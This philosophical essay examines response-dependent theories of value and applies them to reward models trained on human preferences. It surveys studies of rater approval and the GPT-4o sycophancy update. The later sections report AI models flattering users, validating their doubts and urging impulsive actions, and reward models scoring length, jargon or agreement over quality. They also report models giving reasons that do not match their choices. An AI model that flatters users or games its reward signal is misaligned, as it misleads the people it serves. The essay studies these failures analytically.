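In an example from Bradley, a conductor is irritated because someone coughed, and that person happened to be Bob. "Someone coughed" is the better explanation because it leaves out an irrelevant detail. Similarly, "it was good" might explain approval better than "it relieved fear" when we don't care about the details. But the cases differ, because we can say what it is for someone to cough without mentioning the conductor's irritation, while these accounts identify value as whatever causes the response.

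A complete disjunction would also make the account vulnerable to Johnston's argument again. Suppose "good" names the disjunction of every feature that would win the approval of people as they actually are, including features that nothing has yet had. Then we can know a priori that, in any possible situation, a thing is good if and only if it is disposed to draw approval from people as they actually are. If Johnston asks why the nurse's act is disposed to draw approval from people as they actually are, the answer "because it is good" is again a solecism by his principle. We could avoid this by including only the features of things that people have already come across, but then a new kind of excellence might win everyone's approval and still not be good.

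Alternatively, "good" might name several properties, as "jade" names two different minerals. Each property would cause approval in its own cases, so no explanation would be missing. Yablo reports that Jackson thinks we could accept a similar split for "yellow", provided there were only a few kinds of yellow. But there are probably a great many kinds of good thing, and we compare them. Hospital managers choosing between hiring another night nurse and buying better chairs want to know which would do more good. If "good" names one property of nursing and another of chairs, it is hard to see what they are trying to find out.

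There may also be too many candidates for what each word names. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, points out that Jackson's method assumes that exactly one set of properties satisfies folk morality. If folk morality is so easy to satisfy that some set is sure to do so, more than one set may. Similarly, "relieves suffering" and "relieves suffering that the sufferer didn't choose" might fit equally well all the cases from which people learned the word "good". Only the first applies to massaging a marathon runner's sore feet, and our past responses may not determine which of the two "good" names.

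### When another community responds differently

If our responses determine what our word "good" names, other people's responses presumably determine what their word names. Suppose the rivers of another planet contain a clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H₂O, and the people there call it "water". When they say "water isn't H₂O", they aren't contradicting us, because they are talking about something else. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons used moral versions of this story, known as Moral Twin Earth, against realists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink. Holland (2001) used it against response-dependent accounts in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*.

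In Yates's version, we judge actions by duty and our twins judge them by consequences. If a politician pays for a children's clinic purely to win votes, we say that this wasn't a good thing to do, and our twins say that it was. If each population's actual responses determine what its word "good" refers to, both of us are right, and we no more disagree than people who use "water" for different liquids. Yet this looks just like the dispute between consequentialists and their opponents on Earth, whom we take to be discussing the same subject.

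Holland directs the argument at accounts on which "good" names a disposition, but the argument works equally well if "good" names the ground of that disposition. He also rejects accounts on which goodness varies with the population, and concludes that the dispositional theory of value is false.

LeBar replies that if the twins' judgments are justified, it is chauvinistic to tie value to our own responses. He also suggests that the example misleads us, because our intuitions about it depend on how we actually respond, and we are applying them to a place where people respond differently. This may be true, but the same suspicion would apply to our intuition that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it, and few people are willing to give up that intuition.

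LeBar's advice not to tie value to our own responses also creates a problem for anyone who identifies goodness with the ground. Suppose that, in any possible situation, goodness is whatever property causes people to approve in that situation. Goodness and the disposition to draw approval then necessarily go together again, and Johnston's argument applies again. The connection was contingent only because we tied "good" to our *actual* responses. LeBar himself can do without that tie because he doesn't think that response-dependence has to be a priori.

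Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, replies that Holland's argument works only against accounts that link moral value directly to responses. We could instead give a response-dependent account of more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, and build a moral theory from them. This seems promising, because it is less clear that two communities disagree when they apply "harmful" to different things. If our twins enjoyed electric shocks, we might simply agree that shocks don't harm them. But we would then need to explain how to get from harm and benefit to what is right, and our twins might respond differently at that stage too.

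The problem also arises without a second planet. According to Yablo, Jackson accepts that if groups within our own community ended up with different mature moralities, they would mean different things by their moral words. It seems to follow that if today's factions will never agree, they may not be communicating even now. Jackson says that folk morality includes a commitment to eventual agreement, and cites our willingness to argue as evidence. Yablo replies that this willingness could be explained just as well by people always *hoping* to find some basis for agreement.

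Yablo thinks that working out together how to act is too important for us to let people opt out by saying they mean something different by "right". We treat a difference in meaning as "a diagnosis of the very last resort". In return, we have to give up claiming that our moral views follow from what "right" means, and accept that no moral theory is ever final. This view would preserve our disagreement with our twins, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that our actual responses have already fixed what "good" names.

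Elliott and Isserow give a more general defence in *Moral Kombat*, arguing that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for *analytic naturalism*, the family of views that includes Jackson's. People can certainly disagree without contradicting each other. If we and our twins had to decide together whether to put up a statue of the politician, we could oppose each other whatever our words meant. However, this is a disagreement in what we want, whereas one attraction of response-dependent accounts was that they treated judgments of value as beliefs that could be true or false.

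### Realism with a story about words

If goodness is the relief of suffering, or a long list of such properties, it isn't obvious what makes the account response-dependent. Vallentyne thinks an account of this kind is a form of objectivism, because our responses help us single out a property that has no essential connection with them. It may be the same property that realists like Boyd and Brink believe in. He thinks this holds even for an account that defines wrongness as a disposition, provided it fixes once and for all whose responses count. Lewis described his own theory as subjectivist, but Vallentyne classifies it as objectivist too.

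Vallentyne's argument for the dispositional case assumes that attributes that necessarily go together are identical. One could deny this, since having equal sides and having equal angles necessarily go together in triangles but seem to be different properties. Someone who adds "actual" to the approval account can therefore insist that goodness is still a disposition, but they then have to face Johnston's original argument. If they avoid that argument by identifying goodness with the disposition's ground, they accept Vallentyne's conclusion.

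The two accounts imply opposite answers to Socrates' question to Euthyphro. On the approval account, the nurse's act is good because people would approve of it. If goodness is the ground, people approve of the act because it is good, and their approval explains only why they *call* such acts "good". Because Yates takes response-dependence to be a claim about the nature of properties, he sets Pettit's theory aside for this sort of reason.

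Pettit can reply that "good" is still connected to our responses in a way that "square" isn't, because people who understand "good" can know a priori that good things are the ones that would draw approval. He also distinguishes the *real essence* of redness, which physics can describe, from its *nominal essence*, which unifies it for those who talk about it. Its nominal essence is that it makes things look red. In *Response-Dependence Theories*, he recommends this approach to people who want to accept response-dependence without revising common sense too deeply, and says it also lets them be realists.

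Realism and response-dependence may be compatible. *Response-Dependent Realism* distinguishes modest moral realism, which requires only that moral judgments can be true or false, from a more robust kind that also concerns whether they depend on us. Even the original approval account is realist in the modest sense.

Pettit's distinction arguably matters more for goodness than for redness, because what makes things good varies so much. If kindnesses, verdicts and chairs have nothing in common except that we approve of them, we can't say what unifies good things without mentioning our responses. This makes it more natural to call the account response-dependent, and harder to believe that a single property, goodness, causes us to approve of them all.

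## What a reward model leaves out when approval counts as quality

Companies that build AI systems have to decide in practice how approval relates to quality. They want good answers, but training works by increasing a numerical score. Many companies therefore ask people, known as *raters*, which of two answers they prefer. They train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the system that answers users. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

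If a higher score from a reward model counts as higher quality, quality depends on approval, much as goodness does on the approval account. We can ask whether raters still prefer answers because those answers are better. Nobody seems to have published an application of Johnston's argument to reward models, so the one that follows is new.

### From choices to scores

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is to blot the stain and rinse it with cold water. Answer B is to soak the jumper in bleach, which ruins wool. Raters see both answers and pick one.

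The reward model is a neural network that takes a question and one answer as input and produces a number, *r*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the standard formula, which comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

> probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives that choice. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty.

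Suppose that 75 of 100 raters prefer A. For this pair alone, the penalty is smallest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.75, the share of raters who chose it. That requires exp(−gap) to equal 1/3, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 90 raters had preferred A, the gap would have been ln 9, or about 2.20. If all 100 had, no finite gap would minimize the penalty, and training would keep pushing the scores apart.

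Only the gap between the two scores affects how well they fit the choices. Scores of 101.10 and 100 fit as well as scores of 1.10 and 0. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, we can add any amount to both scores without changing the fit, as long as that amount depends only on the question. So the choices can show at most that A is better than B, not that either is any good. Even if both answers had recommended bleach, people would probably still have chosen one more often than the other.

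The 1.10 difference between the scores is just the natural logarithm of 75 divided by 25. Saying that the raters preferred A because its score is higher therefore amounts to saying that three times as many raters chose A as chose B because three times as many did, with no mention of cold water or bleach.

The formula also gives the same gap whatever explains the raters' choices. Perhaps 75 of them were sure about A and 25 were sure about B, or perhaps they all wavered and would each pick A three times out of four. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think it can be reasonable to train on a wavering rater's choices if the rater is giving different weight to real considerations on different occasions, but not if the rater has no preference or is responding to the order in which the answers appear.

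### Four things "better" could mean

Whether Johnston's argument applies depends on what we mean by quality. The table lists four possible meanings of "A is better than B" and shows each one substituted into the ordinary explanation of why most raters preferred A.

| What "A is better than B" means | What "most raters preferred A because it was better" becomes |
|---|---|
| Most of the raters preferred A. | Most of the raters preferred A because most of the raters preferred A. |
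| Raters are disposed to prefer A. | Most of the raters preferred A because raters are disposed to prefer it. |
| A has more of the features that cause raters to prefer answers. | Most of the raters preferred A because it has more of the features that cause raters to prefer answers. |
| A is better by a standard that doesn't depend on raters, whose choices are only evidence of this. | Most of the raters preferred A because it is better by that standard. |

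If quality is just recorded approval, saying that raters approved of a response because it was good explains nothing. Philosophers of economics have made a similar objection to the view that preferences are just choices. On that view, "I chose the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" means that I chose it because I chose it.

People comparing AI systems can easily start treating approval as quality, though few would defend that as a theory of quality. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone is a *win rate*, which measures how often people prefer one system's answers to another's. That claim is about what the data can support, and someone who goes further and defines quality as the win rate can no longer explain a system's wins by saying that its answers are better.

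If quality is a disposition, we can use Menzies and Pettit's reply. "Because it was better" can explain the choices by ruling out that A won through careless clicking or because it always appeared first on the screen. But it can't explain why raters are disposed to prefer A.

The framework Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use fits this reading well. They suppose that each rater has a hypothetical choice for every pair of answers they might have seen, although we observe only the choices they actually make. Guala similarly argues in *Preferences* that the preferences economists study are dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have different causes in different decision-makers. In one of his examples, two men go to the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he believes his favourite is closed. Likewise, a rater who picks the bleach may want the jumper to survive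 as much as anyone, but believe that bleach is safe for wool.

The approval account would discount her choice because she doesn't know the facts, so the conditions aren't suitable. A company that trains on raters' choices without filtering them doesn't discount choices like hers. It has in effect replaced "suitable conditions" with whatever conditions the raters happened to work in.

If quality is whatever causes approval, then A's quality can explain why the raters preferred it. They may have preferred A because its advice wouldn't ruin the jumper, and that is what made it better. The explanation has to name the particular feature, because "some feature that makes raters prefer it" only describes the disposition again. And if A's greater length swayed the raters, then on this view being longer is part of what made A better.

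We may not even be able to tell from the choices which feature was responsible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers about professional topics, which tend to have a formal tone. If topic and tone always went together, we couldn't separate their effects, however many choices we collected. They also imagine medical experts who ask about obscure subjects, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. Expertise affects both which answers these experts see and which they prefer, so a reward model could overvalue jargon.

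Finally, approval might be evidence of a quality that doesn't depend on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes the usual assumption that preference data reflects an unknown "ground truth reward", which encodes the traits developers want. Then there is no a priori biconditional for Johnston to attack, and "They preferred A because it was better" is an ordinary claim that could be false. Even if A is better because it saves the jumper, the raters may have chosen it for its friendly tone.

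But we need a reason to think that approval is good evidence of quality, and the formula doesn't provide one, because it gives a gap of 1.10 whatever caused the choices. Quality may not be the only cause. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters' beliefs about what an AI system can do also affect which of its actions they prefer.

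It also isn't enough to say that the choices reflect a hidden reward, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat as one the rater assigns to an answer internally. "She chose A because she valued it more" is informative, but about her rather than the answer. The rater who trusted bleach also chose what she valued more. To treat approval as evidence of quality, we have to say what makes an answer good apart from anyone's valuing it. This is easy for advice about jumpers and much harder for a poem.

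### What the network computes

So far the scores have been numbers that fit a set of choices. A trained network instead computes its scores from the text. It doesn't receive the raters' votes as input, and it can score an answer that no rater has seen. If safe advice about fabrics tended to win in the training data, the network may have learned to score answers with such advice higher. It would then encode one of the causes of approval, even though its only output is a number.

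The network's score for A is therefore not equivalent a priori to any fact about the raters. "The raters preferred A because the network gives it a higher score" makes sense but is false, since the raters chose before the network had learned from their choices. The same feature of A might have led both to the raters' choices and to the network's score. In that case, we could learn something about the raters by studying the network.

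*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding out what a reward model responds to. The researchers train a second model to compare two answers and suggest what the higher-scoring one does that the other doesn't, such as giving a concrete example. They then add this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the suggestion is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. Suggestions that pass both tests become training data for the second model.

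For one reward model, this training raised the share of suggestions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. In every combination of models tested, more than half of the suggestions still failed at least one test, although a clumsy rewrite could make even a correct suggestion fail.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes another approach, testing how well the internal representations of reward models capture preferences along six dimensions. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its score, so changing the text gives more direct evidence of what the score depends on.

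Examining a reward model can show us which features raise its scores, but raters may have preferred answers for other reasons. If raters chose the safer answers, and these were usually also longer, the model could predict their choices very well by measuring length. But it would also give a high score to a long, unsafe answer, such as one that recommended bleach.

### Whether a training target defines anything

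An engineer might object that a reward model's score is a tool, not an analysis of the concept of quality. Johnston's argument applies only to a biconditional that is both a priori and necessary, and nobody has to believe one to train a reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, explains that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't imply that human values are literally a single number. The formula is useful because it gives engineers a simple penalty to minimise.

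A forum post, *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?*, makes the related point that a reward can be useful even when it is given for something the trainer doesn't value for its own sake. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may reward it when its front paws are slightly off the ground, because the reward helps the dog learn to stand.

This objection is correct about training, and Johnston's argument gives no reason to stop using reward models. But people also use scores to talk about quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sums up a reward model's job with the question "How good is this whole answer?" This is natural shorthand and needn't define anything. But suppose a company announces that its new system gives better answers and, when asked what "better" means, replies that it means what raters prefer. That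 definition makes it a priori and necessary, for anyone who uses the word that way, that an answer is better if and only if raters prefer it. The company then can't explain why raters prefer the new answers by saying that they are better.

Someone who treats the score as a tool also needs a separate way to tell whether the tool works. The dog trainer can see whether the dog is standing without counting the treats. If a company can check its answers only by asking more raters, then in practice it is aiming at approval, whatever it believes about quality. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes developers as having substituted preferences for values. Developers can do this without believing that preferences and values are the same thing, but they still need a way to tell when the two differ.

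### The reasons behind a preference

Raters already need some idea of quality to do their job. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that raters usually judge whether something is good of its kind, for example how well an answer follows the instructions. If a rater asks what counts as following them well, the company can't reply that it is whatever she and the other raters choose, because that would give her no basis for choosing. An account on which good things are those that people would judge good has the same difficulty.

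Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. Saying that someone prefers A to B ranks the two but leaves out what is good about either. They suggest thinking of a decision as three stages, in which people first evaluate the options by several standards, then decide how much each standard matters in the situation, and finally choose.

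A rater might find that A is the more accurate answer and B the more cheerful one, decide that accuracy matters more when a mistake could ruin a jumper, and pick A. "She preferred A because it was better" is then short for an explanation that mentions accuracy. The gap between the two answers' scores reflects only her choice, so it would be the same if she had picked A because it was shorter.

The reasons behind a rater's approval matter when the questions change. A rater who cares about accuracy will prefer a long, correct answer to a short, wrong one, while a rater who cares about brevity may not. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that unless we know why people prefer what they do, we are unlikely to predict how their preferences will extend to new cases in ways they would endorse. They think a reward model's single score may still be enough in limited settings, such as planning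 a trip or solving maths homework, where people often know how to weigh one value against another.

Their complaint resembles Johnston's but doesn't depend on it. Johnston objects to a definition that makes an explanation empty, whereas they object to a summary that leaves the explanation out, so their complaint applies even to engineers who treat the score as only a tool. They also note that reasons can justify our actions even if, as some psychologists think, those reasons don't usually cause them. A list of a rater's reasons might then show that her choice was sensible without showing what caused it.

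### Reward models that give reasons

Some newer reward models write out reasons before they choose between two answers. *RM-R1* (2025) describes models that write their own criteria for a conversation and then compare the answers against them. The prompt in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tells the model to consider accuracy, helpfulness and other standards, and not to be swayed by the answers' length or order. Such models might seem to supply the explanation that a bare score leaves out.

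However, according to *R-Align* (2026), developers typically train such models only to make the same choices as the raters, and leave the reasoning unchecked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain that this is risky because a model choosing between only two options can easily pick the right one for a bad reason. Bad reasoning is much less likely to produce the right answer to a difficult maths problem, which has many possible wrong answers. They found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even in leading models. In one of their examples, a model rightly prefers one account of the French Revolution to another, but it calls both factually correct and praises only the preferred one's structure. The human critic had preferred that account because the other contained historical errors.

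Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the problem by breaking human raters' explanations into separate points and counting how many of them a model also made. In one test, the models compared two sets of advertisements for a game, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same set as the human expert. The expert had noticed that the other set broke the limit and left out the game's name, and o3 made both points. But o3-mini praised the chosen set for its emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters", without checking that the label was true.

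They then trained a model in two ways. When they rewarded it only for matching the raters' choices, it gave 21% of the human reasons, down from 25%. The share of its stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they also rewarded it for giving the human reasons, it gave 37% of them, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Its choices also improved. The larger of two models was 82% accurate on a separate test of difficult judgments, compared with 76% after training on choices alone.

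Trained on human approval recorded only as choices, the model learned to agree with people but got worse at explaining why they chose what they did. The researchers addressed this by collecting the reasons separately. Even then, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determine its choice. When the researchers rewarded the model for its reasons alone, it began to make choices that contradicted them.

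*Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that a model's reasons can differ from a person's and still be valid, or resemble them while relying on unsupported claims. It proposes treating the reasons as an argument that should support the choice, which is a different aim from explaining what the raters did. If they chose cold water over bleach because the answer sounded friendly, a model that mentioned only the damage to wool could give an excellent argument that they were right without explaining why they approved. To explain that, it would have to mention the friendly tone.

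## What studies find about why raters approve

Most preference datasets record which answer a rater chose but not why. Researchers have tried to infer the causes of approval from these choices and from experiments on raters.

A feature of an answer may predict approval, cause it or justify it. Suppose raters usually choose answers set out as numbered lists. The list format then predicts approval. It causes approval only if fewer raters would have chosen the same answer written as a paragraph. Raters may instead be responding to the care taken over the answer, if careful writers tend to use lists. The format justifies approval only if it is a good reason to prefer the answer. A list helps someone follow steps for getting wine out of a jumper, but it doesn't improve a letter of condolence, even if many raters prefer the letter that way.

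### Predicting choices from a list of features

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wanted to know whether human choices encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowd workers' choices from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Finally, the researchers fitted this formula to the choices:

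> probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

Each *f* is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each *w* is a weight estimated from the choices. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, but it splits the difference between the two scores into a term for each named feature.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had held back. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, got about 72% right. No single feature mattered much. Other things being equal, an answer with one of the most predictive features had about a 56% chance of winning, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely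 to win.

Unlike a bare score, these weights mention things like truthfulness, but they still show only what predicts approval.

A separate experiment came closer to testing why people approve of an answer. For each of 266 misconceptions, the researchers produced one answer that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and another that agreed with the user as persuasively as possible. Crowd workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was difficult. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeable answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

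The workers in this experiment couldn't look anything up, and they weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeable answers didn't flatter them. When they chose such an answer, it had probably convinced them. Raters could therefore approve of sycophantic answers out of vanity in one setting and ignorance in another, and letting them check the facts would help only when the cause is ignorance.

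### Letting the data suggest the features

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose explanations for raters' choices, so it can find causes that nobody thought to list in advance. The model receives a pair of answers and the human's choice, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers merge similar principles, count how often each one picks the answer that the human picked, and keep the few that match most often. They call the result a constitution, after a method in which an AI system judges answers by written principles. A good constitution lets a model reproduce the original choices.

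To test whether the principles helped a model predict people's choices, the researchers reversed every choice in a sample from the AlpacaEval dataset, so that a model couldn't succeed just by picking the answers people usually like. GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed choices in one half of the sample when given a constitution of principles drawn from the other half, compared with 27% without one.

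They also used the method to look for biases. The principle "choose the numbered list" matched the human choice in 73% of the AlpacaEval pairs to which it applied. The figure was 62% in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two AI answers, and 72% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial topics. A principle of putting neutrality before information matched the human choice 41% of the time in Chatbot Arena but 58% in PRISM.

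Findeis and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether the original raters used any of these principles, and that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) identify how paired answers differ before looking at which one raters chose. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. A language model examines pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then test which features are associated with being chosen, after controlling for length. Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average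 score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Raters' preferences varied a great deal between datasets. Answers with flippant jokes were more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. One of the strongest patterns appeared in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, where answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. It seems unlikely that the raters disliked environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked, so the raters were probably marking down irrelevance. A reward model that learned to mark down sustainability would give low scores to good answers about how to cut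 household waste.

Movva and colleagues say that they can't be sure their features cause approval, but that a model can learn a feature either way. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, a 2026 study of how citations relate to human and AI preferences, makes the same point about AI judges.

Predicting what raters will choose also doesn't show whether their choices are right. In Chatbot Arena, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, often against answers with unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers could not have learned from the votes alone that they should reverse them, so they had to judge for themselves that the voters had chosen badly.

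### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can test whether a feature causes approval by changing it and keeping everything else as similar as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both versions had the marks of rewriting. For each feature, people compared 100 such pairs, with three judging each pair, and four reward models scored them.

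The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher more than 60% of the time. Verdicts from reward models and AI judges differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's verdict and −0.12 with the human one, so people mildly disliked the features that the models rewarded.

The training data suggest how this came about. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have accompanied expertise in those answers, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of the medical experts. When the researchers rewrote answers to isolate the effect of jargon, people liked it less. However, some of the rewriting was extreme. A reader who objects to "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer about exercise might still welcome an occasional technical term.

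Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. Conflict with human judgments fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. People often prefer lists, and the original models had matched that preference fairly well. Training the models to give lists lower scores in general made them worse at predicting people's preferences, whether or not those preferences are right.

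A reward model may favor a feature for reasons unrelated to the raters' preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained small reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and loser in a random half of the pairs, so the labels contained no information about what anyone preferred. One model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length.

Approval can also depend on things outside the answer. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story in 99 ways, and the other was GPT-4's attempt at the same exercise. When the passages were correctly labeled, people chose GPT-4's 47.8% of the time. When the labels were swapped, they chose it 61.5% of the time. The passages were the same and the researchers assigned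 the labels at random, so the labels caused the 13.7-point difference.

### Causes that justify approval

Explaining a rater's choice by a label or a numbered list is informative whatever quality turns out to be, because we can describe these features without mentioning approval. But raters chose an answer because it was better only if the feature that caused their choice is also part of what makes the answer better, and an experiment on raters can't settle whether it is.

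*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides the features of an answer into "causal" attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and "spurious" ones, such as length and formatting. "Causal" refers to what determines an answer's quality rather than what influences raters, so length would count as spurious even if an experiment proved that longer answers win because they are longer. The method assumes that the true reward depends only on the causal attributes, and that this relationship would stay the same with a different rater. It therefore treats quality as independent of who the raters are, and it requires a prior judgment about which features can justify their approval.

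We can test whether raters are sensitive to merit if we have another way to tell good answers from bad. Sharma's misconceptions provide one, and people passed that test except when the mistakes were hard to spot. Another comes from one of Queneau's exercises, which bans the letter *e*. GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose it, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labelled as human-written. The samples are small, but the human label gave the faulty passage no advantage. Perhaps people rely less on labels when they can check a passage against a rule.

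### Agreeing with users who are right

Agreement with the user can also be a merit. If someone correctly says that whales are mammals, a good answer agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared the preferred answers with the others in three datasets:

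| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred agreement overall, but only slightly, and often where it was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the preference for agreement was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For moral claims that the grader judged invalid, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena.

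This narrows the conclusion we can draw from Sharma and colleagues' work. Some of the approval that agreement predicts is probably approval of correct answers, although their formula did count truthfulness as a separate feature. Approval of correct answers can't explain the Chatbot Arena result. Voters there are real users, who may be judging answers to their own claims, whereas the workers who produced HH-RLHF only imagined that they had written the requests. That might make Chatbot Arena's voters more susceptible to flattery, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

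Even when raters reward agreement for a good reason, a reward model may learn simply that agreement is good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues mathematically that training on the reward model's scores increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers that the original system would produce. A small average preference for agreement can therefore still have a large effect, because training favours the highest-scoring answers.

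### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A later, longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

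The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this signal and other changes, including changes to the model's memory of users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that separated the effects.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, though none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

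If a better model is one that users prefer in a test, this can't have been the wrong decision, because users had preferred the new version. OpenAI said it has a responsibility to "interpret that feedback correctly", which makes sense if approval is evidence of quality, since people can misread evidence. It also listed whether users like an answer as one consideration alongside whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. People who believe approval is only evidence can still trust it too much, as OpenAI seems to have done.

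A defender of the approval account can describe the episode differently. In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still approval, but under better conditions. Users who gave a thumbs-up to flattery would then be like the townspeople who admire the swindler because they haven't seen the books. The expert testers' unease was also a response, and the defender might count them as better judges. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback in the days after the release, so disapproval may have helped persuade it to withdraw the update.

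The withdrawal therefore shows that OpenAI didn't equate quality with the approval it had measured, but OpenAI might still have equated it with approval under suitable conditions. The second account's concern about mental health and emotional reliance is better evidence that it didn't. Someone might be satisfied for years with an assistant that encouraged them to make bad decisions. If OpenAI would count that as a failure, it treats even long-term approval as evidence of quality rather than as quality itself.

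### Whether raters know what moved them

People's explanations of why they approve of something aren't always reliable. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences that didn't exist.

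Wu tested whether something similar happens when people rate AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs. After four of these choices, Wu asked them to justify their decision but showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which contained factual errors, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

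In 21% of the swaps, people gave reasons that came from the answer they had rejected, so those reasons can't have led to their original choice. In 34.5%, the reasons fitted the answer they had chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". So people can invent reasons without noticing, but many seem to remember something about what they chose. They might have noticed more of the swaps if the page had shown both answers, as many rating systems do.

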